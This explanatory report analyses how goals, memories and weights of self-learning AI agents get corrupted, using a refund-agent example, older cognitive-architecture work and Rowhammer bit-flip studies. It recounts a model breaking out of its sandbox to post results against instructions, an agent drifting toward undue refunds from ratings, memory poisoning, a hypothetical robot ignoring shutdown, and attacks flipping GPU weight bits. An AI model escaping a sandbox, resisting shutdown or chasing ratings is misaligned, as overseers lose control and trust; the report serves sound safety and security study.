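# Goal and memory integrity in AI systems that learn and modify themselves

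## What can be corrupted in a system that learns and changes itself

An AI system has goal and memory integrity if its goals, constraints, memories and learning rules have not changed without authorisation. The subject belongs partly to computer security and partly to AI safety. It matters most for systems that keep learning after release, because they routinely alter their own stored state, and a harmful alteration can look much like a useful one. Damage to a stored goal or memory may leave every skill intact, so that the system competently does the wrong thing, whereas damage to an ordinary program often causes a crash or nonsensical output. Early writing on the subject compared damage to goals and memories to brain injury and memory disorders, and held that self-checking could deal with accidents but not with intruders.

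A goal here is what the system should bring about, whether it is a written instruction, a reward or a tendency produced by training. A constraint, such as "ask before deleting", limits how the system may pursue the goal. Corruption is any change to goals, constraints, memories, learning rules or the model itself that the people responsible did not intend or approve. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines integrity as the absence of improper system alterations and, for security, takes "improper" to mean "unauthorized". That test is hard to apply to a system that learns, because its owners authorised the learning in general but usually nobody approved each thing it learned.

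### Where an agent keeps its goals and memories

A large language model on its own turns text into more text. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as adding ways to pursue goals, keep context or memory, plan, and act through external tools. The agent works in a loop in which it observes the current state, reasons about its objective, picks an action, and uses the result in its next decision.

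One example is an agent that handles refund requests for an online shop. The shop refunds faulty goods within 30 days of delivery, and a human supervisor decides all other requests. After each case, the customer may leave a rating, and the agent writes itself a note about what it learned.

The agent's general tendencies, such as helpfulness towards customers and wariness of fraud, are stored in its weights, the numbers in a neural network that training sets and that determine its behaviour. No single weight can be read as a rule. The 30-day policy is stored as readable text in the standing instructions, which the operator writes and the agent receives at the start of every session. These instructions enter the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, which serves as the agent's working memory. The window also holds the conversation with the customer and whatever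 the tools return, all as one run of text. Because the window's length is limited, some of this text has to be dropped or summarised during a long job, and an instruction can disappear from the window while the file it came from remains intact.

The agent's notes go into persistent memory, a store outside the model that the agent reads again in later sessions. Its tools are programs that it can call to look up an order or pay a refund. Tools can also enforce constraints, as when a payment tool rejects any sum above $200. An ordinary program runs around all of this, assembling the context window, fetching notes, passing requests to tools and enforcing permissions. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) groups the running environment, memory stores, tool interfaces, data pipelines and permissions as the "Core" of an agent, and gives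 an example of why a sound model is not enough. If an agent that responds to security incidents acquires a false memory entry that a certain type of alert is always benign, it may repeatedly suppress valid alarms, even though its model and tools are unchanged.

The learning rule is harder to locate because it is spread across several parts of the system. In the refund agent, the surrounding program determines when to save a note, a standing instruction directs the model to record what worked, and the weights shape how the model writes the note.

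### The update formula

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write one step of such learning as

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ (theta) stands for the parts of the agent that can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps it follows to carry out a task). The trajectory τ (tau) records one task as a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, up to a final state. The feedback r comes from the environment or from an internal measure, such as the agent's criticism of its own work. The update rule f takes θ, τ and r and produces the updated agent, θ′. A single update may change only one component.

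The formula has no separate symbol for goals and standing instructions. A trained goal is part of the model, and a written one belongs to whichever component the agent stores it in. The formula therefore doesn't separate what should change, such as tips on tracing a lost parcel, from what shouldn't, such as the 30-day limit. A designer who wants that separation must build it into f, because the usual design target doesn't include it either. Shao and colleagues describe the designer's aim as finding the f that maximises a utility u(τ, r) summed over many tasks, where u is typically a function of performance. If u measures only performance, an update that improves performance by weakening a constraint counts as an improvement.

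Over a series of tasks, the formula's output becomes part of its next input: θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ). The agent produces the trajectory τᵢ using its current parts θᵢ, so a bad note affects what the agent does, which affects the record and the ratings, which affect the next set of notes. Baek and colleagues trace the same route in security terms, from a manipulated observation to persistent memory, then to later plans, and then to the use of privileged tools. An investigator may well find corruption in a different part of the system from the one where it entered.

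### Four ways into one refund agent

Corruption can enter at any of the four terms on the right-hand side of the formula, and the symptoms differ.

The stored system, θ, can be corrupted while the records and ratings stay accurate. For example, a faulty file transfer might change the refund limit in an agent's standing instructions from "30 days" to "300 days". The agent still checks delivery dates, quotes the policy and rejects requests that fall outside it, but it applies the wrong limit. An observer sees polite, consistent decisions and a growing number of refunds on goods that customers have owned for months. Comparing the file with an approved copy quickly reveals the error. If the same change occurred in the weights, there would be no line of text to compare. The operator could still compute a checksum, a short number that changes when any part of a file changes, but if the agent retrains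 every night, the checksum differs every morning anyway. A better test is to give the agent a fixed set of cases and check whether its answers have changed.

The record of experience, τ, is corrupted when the warehouse system reports a returned parcel that never arrived. The agent pays the refund, and its log shows a return, a payment and a grateful customer. The agent concludes that customers who promise to send an item back do so, which follows from the record but is false. Reading the log alone won't reveal the error, because the log is internally consistent; someone has to count the parcels. Omissions can also corrupt the record. If a summary leaves out the supervisor's remark that one refund was a special exception, the agent treats that refund as a precedent.

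The feedback, r, can be corrupted if a software bug attaches each rating to the wrong case. The agent then receives praise for refunds that annoyed customers and complaints for refunds that pleased them, even though the policy file and the case records are accurate. An observer sees the agent's habits drift in ways that customers' actual opinions cannot explain, and the cause stays hidden until somebody matches the ratings to order numbers.

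Genuine ratings can also corrupt an agent's memory, though more subtly. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, an agent granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and from then on associated refunds with high ratings. The average rating may then rise, but the shop will also pay out more money. The rating measured whether the customer was pleased, while the shop wanted refunds to be correct. The fault could lie with the feedback, for being a poor stand-in for the goal, or with the update rule, for building a habit on a single case, and the formula does not determine which. Either way, this is corruption because the agent's memory now contains a lesson that nobody responsible for the agent intended.

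Something similar may have happened in business. Amla (2026), a senior vice president at the technology services company Kyndryl, describes a customer-service agent that a customer persuaded to grant a refund. The customer then left a glowing public review, and the agent began to grant refunds more freely, although nobody had hacked it. In a shorter account in the news outlet Digital Today, an IBM vice president describes an agent that approved refunds against policy, which may be the same case. These anecdotes come from companies that sell AI services. They make the mechanism plausible in practice but don't show how common it is.

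The last component that can be corrupted is the update rule, f. Suppose the shop lets the agent keep a lesson only after ten similar cases and the supervisor's signature, and a software release accidentally drops both conditions. All the records and ratings are true, and the policy file matches its approved copy. Nothing looks wrong at first, because a bad update rule does its harm through notes the agent hasn't written yet. Then odd lessons accumulate, and when the operator deletes them and restores last week's memory, they return within days. Bad ratings could also cause this, so to check the update rule, an engineer would run a stored batch of records and ratings through an approved copy of the rule and compare the result with the agent's actual memory. This test assumes that f is separate from θ. If the model writes its own notes or can edit the program that does the updating, a change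 to the stored system also changes the update rule.

### Accident, attack and the system's own learning

Corruption by any of these routes can be accidental or malicious. Accidental corruption happens without harmful intent, through a slip, a bad decision made in good faith, or a physical event such as a cosmic ray striking a memory chip. Malicious corruption is a change that somebody makes in order to alter what the system does. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish the two by the objective of the person responsible. They use "intruders" to mean malicious entities that try to exceed whatever authority they have, including corrupt insiders and hostile software as well as outside hackers.

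Self-produced corruption occurs when a system's own learning process works as designed but makes a change its designers did not intend. Shao and colleagues call the harmful form "misevolution" and stress that it does not require an outside adversary.

The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues has no natural category for corruption that arises when a system's update rule works as designed. It classifies changes to a system in use as maintenance, a kind of development that involves an external agent, such as a repairer. A refund agent that writes its own notes changes itself without an external agent. There is a practical reason to give such cases a separate category, although the bad results could be classed as accidents because nobody meant any harm. A check for departures from how the system should run may catch a flipped digit or a botched transfer, but when the update rule does exactly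 what its designers wrote, there is no departure to detect.

It may be impossible to tell from a corrupted item how it was corrupted. Take the note "the supervisor accepts refunds without a receipt". A bad restore could have copied it from a test account, a customer could have typed it into the chat hoping the agent would store it, or the agent could have generalised from one exception. The note has the same wording and the same effect on the next decision in each case, so the cases can be distinguished only by provenance, a record of where stored information came from and who wrote it. Origins can also mix. A customer who requests undue refunds and gives five stars for each one is attacking the agent entirely through its own learning.

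### Fault, error and failure

Avižienis and colleagues use separate terms for the harm that comes out of a system, the damage inside it and the cause of the problem, which ordinary speech does not distinguish. A failure is an event in which the service that the system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

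In the refund agent, the bad file transfer is the fault, the figure 300 in the policy file is the error, and the first refund on a 45-day-old purchase is the failure. Weeks may separate them. A fault that has not yet caused an error is dormant, as the weakened update rule is until a case triggers it. An undetected error is latent. Many errors never cause a failure, because no customer asks the relevant question or because somebody overwrites the file first. Whether something counts as an error or a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A memory store that returns a false note has failed as a component, but the agent as a whole contains only an error until it acts on the note.

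A corrupted agent tends to fail without raising an alarm. The refund on day 45 goes out on time, for the right amount and with a friendly message, so the taxonomy would call it an unsignaled failure. Avižienis and colleagues also judge failure against the system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than the written specification, which may be wrong. If the shop's manager had typed 300 by mistake, the agent would fail even while following its instructions exactly. They concede that failures in this sense can be "subjective and disputable". With a learning agent, for example, some of the managers might decide that generous refunds were good for business all along.

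### Out of scope

An action is out of scope when neither the system's operators nor its users authorised it. Corruption concerns what has changed inside the system, so a system can act out of scope without being corrupted, or be corrupted and still act within scope. For example, a false note that makes the refund agent pass every request to the supervisor is corruption, even though the shop permits every resulting action.

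*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an incident that illustrates the opposite combination. OpenAI was testing an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have blocked outside access, and then posted the results publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

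OpenAI reports no tampering. By its account, both instructions were genuine but conflicted, and the model followed the one OpenAI had overridden. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember better kept the model aligned for longer. It does not connect this finding with the GitHub posting, but the model may have lost the Slack instruction from its working memory without any tampering, which would make the incident a less clear example than it appears. The breach alone does not show whether anything inside the system had changed.

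Good behaviour is not reliable evidence that a model respects its constraints, either. OpenAI notes that earlier, less persistent models failed to find a way out of the sandbox and gave up on the public submission. They stayed in scope because they could not get out, so their behaviour is poor evidence that they respected the constraint any more than later models did.

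## The SELF architecture of 2014 and its two kinds of protection

*Artificial Cognition Architectures* (Crowder, Carbone and Friess, 2014) proposed SELF, a system of hardware and software modelled on the human brain that would learn, reason and alter its own structure without human direction. Little of its machinery resembles that of today's language-model agents, but Crowder and colleagues considered what would happen if something corrupted its goals, constraints or memories. They proposed different protections for accidents and attacks, an early statement of the idea that self-checking handles accidents but not intruders.

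### Cognitrons, the mediator and memory

SELF would run on what Crowder and colleagues call the Artificial Cognitive Neural Framework. In 2013 the American defence company Raytheon filed a patent application, *Artificial Continuously Recombinant Neural Fiber Network*, that describes a framework of the same name. It has three main parts: a cognitive system, a mediator and a memory system.

The cognitive system consists largely of small programs. Crowder and colleagues call them Cognitrons, the basic one being a self-contained piece of code that offers one or more software services. Raytheon's "cognitive perceptrons" appear to be the same thing. Each program responds to a particular kind of situation by performing one narrow task, such as extracting a feature from sensor data. Programs that respond to the same situation form a coalition. The framework ranks coalitions by priority, partly according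 to "artificial emotions" that respond to conditions such as a loss of resources. The content of the highest-ranked coalition goes to the whole framework, where it updates memories and prompts actions. Other perceptrons then compare the result of each action with the expected result.

The mediator combines the hypotheses these programs produce and uses them to update memory. It also contains an "artificial prefrontal cortex", named after a brain region involved in planning, which keeps active the patterns that represent the system's goals. Because patterns represent the goals, they are harder to inspect than the refund agent's policy file.

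New information passes through a brief sensory memory into short-term memory. The framework continually refreshes ("rehearses") it there so that it doesn't fade before reaching long-term memory. Long-term memory stores fragments, and recall rebuilds a memory from fragments held in several places. The memory system also broadcasts stored knowledge to the perceptrons, which use it to interpret the next batch of data. A false fragment could thus affect both later recall and later learning, much as a bad note does in the refund agent.

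In Raytheon's scheme, constraints influence an agent's goals and decisions, but they can also change, because the system refines its "drives and constraints" as it learns. Raytheon writes that the process of turning information into knowledge has "no concept of error or non-error". Monitoring agents instead check for convergence towards a given context or divergence from it. The system's definitions of good and bad settle with experience, so part of the standard it checks itself against is learned.

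### The argument of the security chapter

In *Cyber Security Within a Cognitive Architecture*, a chapter of the book, Crowder and colleagues require SELF to protect all its information from accidental and intentional corruption. The system itself handles accidental corruption. Its Cognitrons communicate continuously and cross-check one another, while the framework constantly refreshes memory. These measures are supposed to prevent lost bits, memory failures and catastrophic interference, in which a neural network loses earlier learning when it encounters new kinds of data.

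The claim is plausible for lost bits. Suppose the refund agent keeps three copies of its 30-day limit, and each copy has an independent 1 in 100 chance of damage. The chance that at least two copies are damaged is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000, so a majority vote nearly always recovers the right figure. Refreshing memory is a weaker safeguard unless it draws on a good copy. The rehearsal Raytheon describes stops a memory from fading, but it would preserve a false memory just as well as a true one.

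Catastrophic interference needs a different remedy. Raytheon divides the learning among many specialised "experts" and adds up their answers:

ŷ = Σⱼ yⱼ gⱼ(x)

Here x is the input, yⱼ is the answer of expert j, and gⱼ(x) is the weight that this answer receives for that input. Because each expert mainly influences one region of possible inputs, learning about a new region should leave the others largely undisturbed. The system also keeps a running estimate of each expert's error:

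Eⱼ,ₜ₊₁ = Eⱼ,ₜ + λₜ₊₁[(yₜ − ŷₜ) − Eⱼ,ₜ]

In this formula, yₜ is the target answer at time t, ŷₜ is the system's own answer, and λ determines how much the latest error counts. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system splits the expert in two, shifts the two slightly apart at random and lets them specialise. It removes experts whose weighting becomes small. This design could reduce forgetting, although removing experts might also discard knowledge about rare situations. The error estimate does not protect against false targets, so if someone supplies wrong values of yₜ, the system may create a new expert to learn them.

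Catastrophic interference also fits awkwardly among the accidents, because the network loses earlier knowledge while learning as designed, without a broken part or an attack. That makes it closer to self-produced corruption, for which Crowder and colleagues have no separate category.

Crowder and colleagues then argue that cross-checking and refreshing do not protect SELF from hackers or other intentional corruption. The chapter's abstract gives no reason, but an obvious one is that an intruder may be able to alter whatever the check relies on. Because SELF would be autonomous and would keep changing itself, they say, corrupted information could have devastating effects on its learning, reasoning and memory. They compare these effects to those of head injury and Alzheimer's disease in people.

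They conclude that SELF could act, evolve, remember or learn completely wrongly, or out of scope, if its needs, constraints, goals, memories or algorithms were corrupted or incorrectly modified. In the update formula θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), most of these belong to the stored system θ, while "algorithms" would include the update rule f. The list does not name the record of experience τ or the feedback r separately.

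"Out of scope" has a looser meaning here than for the refund agent. Crowder and colleagues measure scope against "the intentions of a SELF", which could mean its designers' intentions or its own. On the second reading, a SELF with a corrupted goal would stay in scope as long as it pursued that goal. Judging its actions by what operators and users authorised avoids this problem.

### The protections and the missing test

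The security chapter in *Artificial Cognition Architectures* has sections on threats, vulnerabilities, self-diagnostics (identifying existing faults), prognostics (predicting future faults), "self-soothing" and internal encryption.

Raytheon's application includes a health-management system for equipment that shows how the two kinds of protection can work together. Sensors feed a monitor that compares readings with thresholds. A second module looks for anomalies and diagnoses faults, a third estimates how much useful life a component has left, and a fourth recommends what to do. The system can also flag a component whose condition is outside both its normal range and every known path to failure. Some checks come from outside the system. A human analyst assesses major decisions, and engineers may take apart removed parts to see whether the diagnosis was right. These methods suit an engine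 that wears out gradually, but a refund limit can change from 30 to 300 without any gradual decline to detect beforehand.

The sections on self-soothing have titles such as "Deep Breathing", "Imagery" and "Mindfulness". Crowder, Friess and Carbone (2019), in *Artificial Neural Diagnostics and Prognostics*, equate self-soothing with self-healing in artificial neural systems. The system would use emotional memories and recalled states of its artificial nervous system as context for diagnosing itself. They also argue that an autonomous system must assess itself completely to understand how each of its parts influences the others. This approach seems better suited to handling internal disturbances than to stopping an intruder who knows how the assessment works.

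Internal encryption is the listed measure most plainly aimed at intruders. It prevents people without the key from reading stored information, but it doesn't by itself prove that the information is unchanged. It also can't help if a false report arrives through a normal input before the system encrypts it. The chapter's references include work on role-based access control, which grants permissions according to a person's job, and on "need-to-know" authorisation, so Crowder and colleagues may have had limits on access in mind as well.

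None of the book's chapter summaries reports a test of these protections. In the final chapter, *Conclusions and Next Steps*, Crowder and colleagues write "if we can actually build the complete system", so the full SELF did not yet exist. Some components may have run, since that chapter has a section on early research into Cognitrons. The abstract of the 2019 chapter describes an architecture and specifications for software agents but mentions no experiment. Crowder and colleagues' claims about cross-checking and refreshing are therefore best read as design expectations. Nobody appears to have measured how many accidental errors the design would catch, or tried to break into it.

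### Atkinson's induced faults

Crowder and colleagues were concerned with damage to stored information. *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines* (Atkinson, 2015) examines how an autonomous machine can go wrong even when its stored information is intact. Atkinson, a researcher at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, argues that such machines have fault modes (characteristic ways of failing) that other automation lacks, and that an attacker may be able to induce them. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

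An autonomous system in effect chooses its next action by looking for the one with the highest utility. It cannot examine every possible action, obtain every relevant fact or predict every consequence, so it relies on shortcuts and accepts a result that is good enough. Atkinson conjectures that these limits on time, information and computing power are a principal source of the new faults. If so, an attacker might succeed without altering any stored goal, by creating a situation in which a shortcut fails.

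Attention is one of his main examples. An autonomous system needs a way to notice events that deserve a new goal, and each new goal diverts computing resources from existing work. An attacker who triggers this mechanism can therefore draw the system away from what it should be doing. Somebody might flood the refund agent with messages marked urgent until it stops checking delivery dates properly. This attack would involve no corruption, because the agent's policy file, notes and weights would all match their approved copies.

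Atkinson discusses goal conflict at the greatest length. He points out that no planning method can feasibly guarantee finding every conflict in advance, so planners use rules of thumb to search where conflicts are likely. Drawing on a 1987 taxonomy by the AI researcher Marc Luria, he lists five types of conflict, each of which he thinks an attacker could exploit by creating the right conditions. The refund examples below are this report's additions.

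| Type of conflict | Atkinson's description | Possible form in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised intent | An explicit goal conflicts with a default policy or an implicit intention | Told to close every case today, the agent stops waiting for the supervisor |
| Violated defaults | The system has not verified the conditions it assumes by default | The agent assumes that the payment tool still blocks large refunds |
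| Unintended effects | A plan meets a new situation and interacts with it in ways the system did not model | A routine for single items cancels a whole bundle |
| Expressed conflict | A person asserts that a conflict exists, with or without an explanation | A customer claims that the policy contradicts the law |
| Effects cascade | Carrying out a plan causes an unrelated conflict, which may set off more | Fast refunds bring in more parcels than the warehouse can inspect |

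Atkinson illustrates compromised intent with HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has a secret, top-priority goal of investigating a monolith at Jupiter and a default policy of protecting the crew. When the two conflict, HAL relaxes the default and kills the crew, which Atkinson attributes to its certainty that it can finish the mission alone. The film isn't evidence about real machines, but it shows how a system with a genuine goal and a genuine constraint can cause harm through the way it ranks them. The conflicting instructions in OpenAI's contest test were a milder case of the same problem.

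A system may also drop a human's goal because it ranks the goal too low or judges it irrelevant or beyond its abilities. Atkinson calls this indifference. Conversely, a goal that the system generates for itself may override the human's goal. A rescue robot with a built-in function for self-preservation might ignore a shutdown command, and Atkinson stresses that this would not require self-awareness.

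Atkinson's examples about belief come closest to memory corruption. A system that learns about a changing world must be able to withdraw conclusions when new evidence contradicts them. Updating too slowly leaves it with false beliefs, while updating too readily lets an adversary persuade it to abandon true ones. Atkinson suggests that an attacker could do this through ordinary dialogue, for instance with a fallacious appeal to authority that the system fails to challenge. He expects a greater risk in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples and can be biased by their order, recency or frequency. An attacker who can shape the system's beliefs can also cause any of the goal-related faults, because the system plans according to what it believes.

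Atkinson is less helpful on how to prevent any of this. He criticises "ill-informed" attempts to constrain autonomous systems from outside because they sacrifice the ability to act in ways nobody anticipated. Yet he concedes that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently autonomous system will follow explicit policies. His objection to outside constraints looks weak for the refund agent, because the shop may gladly give up some flexibility for a payment limit enforced by a separate tool.

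He ends with five groups of questions for research:

1. Are there new fault modes that attackers can exploit, and which ones can they induce, how and under what circumstances?
2. How can people detect that somebody has subverted an autonomous system or is doing so now?
3. What do "fail safe" and "fail operational" (stopping safely and continuing to work despite a fault) mean for such a system?
4. What are the immediate causes of the symptoms people observe, and how can engineers mitigate them?
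5. What follows if an autonomous system deceives people, whether or not somebody has subverted it, and how do its faults affect human trust, reliance and performance?

The question about deception also bears on self-checking, since a system that may give false reports is a poor witness to its own condition.

### Claims that later cases can test

Crowder and colleagues make the choice of protection depend on whether a corruption was accidental or deliberate. Atkinson's argument makes that division less secure. If an attacker merely induces a fault that also occurs in normal use, a check that recognises the fault might catch both versions, unless the attacker chooses a version that the check misses. Their claims can be compared with actual cases as follows:

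- Cross-checking and memory refresh contain accidental corruption. Accidents that pass a system's own checks, or that its memory routines preserve, would count against this.
- The same measures do not stop deliberate corruption. Taken literally, one attack that a self-check defeats would refute the claim. A more modest version is that a check which works well against accidents works much less well against people trying to evade it.
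- Corrupted goals, constraints or memories make a system act wrongly or out of scope. The cases should show whether its other skills survive.
- Attackers can induce faults that also arise without them. The best evidence would be similar failures in similar systems, one with an attacker and one without.
- Accident and attack cover the ways in which corruption begins. Crowder and colleagues assume this without arguing for it, and harmful changes that a system makes through its own normal learning would be the hardest cases to fit in.

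## Flipped bits in a network's weights

Computers store a network's weights as bits, each either 0 or 1. A cosmic ray or a worn component can flip a bit by accident, and an attacker can flip one deliberately. The physical change can be identical in both cases, so flipped bits are a direct test of Crowder and colleagues' claim that a system can handle accidental corruption by itself but not deliberate corruption.

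### One flip in the number 0.5

Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, which works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent e, and the other 23 give a fraction m. For ordinary values, the number is

± 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + m/2²³)

For 0.5, e is 126 and m is 0, since 2¹²⁶⁻¹²⁷ = 2⁻¹. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the first of these eight digits raises e by 128 to 254, so the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead adds 1 to m, which increases the weight by 2⁻¹ × 2⁻²³ = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

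Flipping any of the other bits does little harm. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the second exponent bit gives about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, which is practically zero. Any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in the top exponent bit, and flipping any of its other 31 bits leaves it between −2 and 2. Only flipping the top exponent bit can make it enormous or, if its absolute value is 1 or more, turn it into infinity or an invalid value.

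A unit in a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. An error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ is negligible in that sum, but a product near 10³⁸ far outweighs every other term and passes into the next layer. The damage from such a large weight still depends on where it is in the network. If its input is zero, the product is zero, and many networks replace negative sums with zero before passing them on.

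### How many weights are vulnerable

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers. The classifiers covered six architectures and recognised handwritten digits, small colour pictures, or photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. The researchers counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits caused a relative accuracy drop (the accuracy lost divided by the original accuracy) of more than 10%.

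In 18 of the models, about 40% to 51% of the weights were vulnerable. In the other model, 99% were, because it used an activation function that lets negative values through, so huge negative weights could do as much damage as huge positive ones. For the eight digit models, Hong and colleagues tested every bit of every weight. A full test of VGG16, an ImageNet model with 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days, so for the ImageNet models they sampled 20,000 weights and flipped only the top exponent bit. According to the abstract, most models had at least one weight whose corruption reduced accuracy by over 90%, but according to the introduction, all 19 did.

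A random flip is less likely to ruin a model than these shares suggest, because it must also hit the right bit. For VGG16, Hong and colleagues divide the 42.1% of weights that are vulnerable by the 32 bits in each weight, which gives a conservative estimate of about 1.3% per random flip. They also cite an earlier experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million weights reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. That result is hard to reconcile with the 1.3% estimate, which implies about 34 damaging flips in 2,600. The earlier experiment probably used a milder kind of error or a different number format.

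An attacker can improve on these odds with Rowhammer, a technique that exploits how memory chips store bits as electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip regularly refreshes it. Repeatedly reading one row of memory cells makes neighbouring rows leak faster, and a cell that loses too much charge before the next refresh changes its value. This lets the attacker alter data without permission to write to it.

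Hong and colleagues simulated such attacks on VGG16, using records of the flips that Rowhammer causes in 12 real memory set-ups. Even when the attacker could not control where the flips landed in the program's memory, the attack succeeded in an average of 15.6 of 25 runs per set-up. In one run, a single flip removed 99.92% of the model's accuracy. Only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program. In a successful attack, the classifier kept running but returned more wrong labels, which Avižienis and colleagues would call an unsignaled failure.

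### GPUHammer and its successors

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with 48 GB of memory. They produced eight bit flips across the four sections of memory they tested. The same methods produced none on an NVIDIA A100 or RTX 3080. They assumed that the attacker and victim take turns using the same card and that its error correction is off.

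Lin and colleagues attacked five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit weights. This format has only five exponent bits, so flipping the top one turns 0.5 into 32,768 rather than 10³⁸, but that is still far outside the normal range for a weight. They tried 50 placements of each model in memory and reported the worst result for each of four flips, two on the top exponent bit and two on fraction bits. The table gives the accuracy of each model's first guess, with one flip of each kind.

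| Model | Before | Top exponent bit flipped | Fraction bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.12% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.02% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.10% | 69.84% |

Random guessing among 1,000 categories would score 0.10%. Picking the worst of 50 attempts overstates the effect of one random flip, but for one of the exponent flips, the average relative drop in accuracy across the models passed 99% within eight attempts. The attack was much less effective on 32-bit versions of the models because none of the eight flips lined up with the top exponent bit.

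Later attacks went beyond flipping bits in individual weights. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes flips in the GPU's page tables, which determine which memory each program can access. The attacker could then read and write anywhere in GPU memory, and so could replace a model's weights outright instead of hoping for a useful flip.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced far more flips by reading the rows next to the target more often than the decoy rows that divert the chip's defences. With error correction off, they got about 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models, compared with 16 in the *GPUHammer* experiments. They found no flips on the cards they tested that had other memory types or newer versions of the same type.

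### What error-correcting memory repairs

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each block of data. Each check bit records whether a particular selection of the data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. When one bit flips, the checks that cover it fail, and the combination of failed checks identifies the bit, so the memory controller can flip it back. Two flips in a block produce a combination that reveals an error but not its location. Three flips can produce the same combination as a single flip somewhere else, in which case the controller flips a bit that was correct.

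This arrangement works well against accidental bit flips. Lin and colleagues infer that the A6000 attaches one check byte to every 16 bytes of data, which gives a 48 GB card about 3 billion blocks. Two unrelated flips therefore have about a 1 in 3 billion chance of landing in the same block. That estimate does not hold if a failing chip damages neighbouring bits together or an attacker keeps hammering the same rows.

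The *GPUThor* experiments show the attacker's advantage. With error correction on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors that the A6000 could detect but not repair, about one an hour. Each one made the card unusable until a reset. They also caused one triple flip, and the card altered a fourth bit and logged the error as corrected. Even when the card detected an error, programs could use the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped them. Lin and colleagues used both kinds of error to take control of the computer that housed the card. They attacked access permissions rather than a model, but weights in the same memory have the same protection.

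Crowder and colleagues' claim is false here if read literally, because error correction, which was designed for accidents, can also stop deliberate attacks. All eight flips in the *GPUHammer* experiments were single flips, which error correction would have repaired. The more modest version of the claim is easier to defend, since a later, stronger attack got past error correction that would still handle nearly all isolated accidents. On the A6000, error correction also takes up about 6.5% of memory and slows machine-learning tasks by 3–10%, according to Lin and colleagues. Many systems leave it off by default.

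Error correction also covers only errors that occur while data is stored. If a processor calculates a wrong value, the memory stores that value with valid check bits.

### Processors that miscalculate during training

Engineers call such errors silent data corruption when the hardware gives no sign of them. The computer may carry out the update rule f incorrectly even when the other parts of the update formula (the stored system, the record and the feedback) are all accurate. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated it occurred every week or two while training Gemini.

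Most earlier studies had injected artificial errors. Ma and colleagues instead obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of real silent errors. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. Even two healthy machines can produce slightly different results if they add numbers in a different order, so they used a compiler that fixed the order of every operation, which meant any remaining difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

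To isolate the effect of a single training step, they first copied the healthy machine's weights over the faulty machine's weights after every step. Each step calculates a gradient, the set of adjustments that should reduce the model's error. Some values inside the calculation were wrong by a factor of more than 100, but the error in the gradient as a whole was at most 5.1% of the gradient's size.

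Ma and colleagues then let the errors accumulate while they trained models from scratch. The training loss, the usual measure of a model's error, was nearly identical on the healthy and faulty machines, even as the weights drifted apart. One faulty machine matched its healthy counterpart exactly until step 450 and then diverged quickly. The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, although some machines made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the faults mainly pushed training onto a different path, and that normal training then moved the models further apart.

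Hardware faults can change a model's weights without making it less accurate. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on six question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. On one task, CosmosQA, reshuffling the training examples on a healthy machine changed 6.7% of the answers, more than the faults changed on all but one of the faulty machines. The altered weights are still corrupted by the definition used here, because nobody intended the hardware to change them, but a test of the model's answers would hardly distinguish them from weights produced by an ordinary reshuffle.

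The remaining machine did ruin its model, which scored 0% on CosmosQA, compared with 90.79% for the healthy machine's model. Its training loss had jumped near the end of the run, leaving no time to recover. Training loss made similar jumps earlier on two other machines, and their models recovered to 90.32%. The experiment trained each model entirely on one machine, so it doesn't show how often a single bad machine among thousands would do comparable damage.

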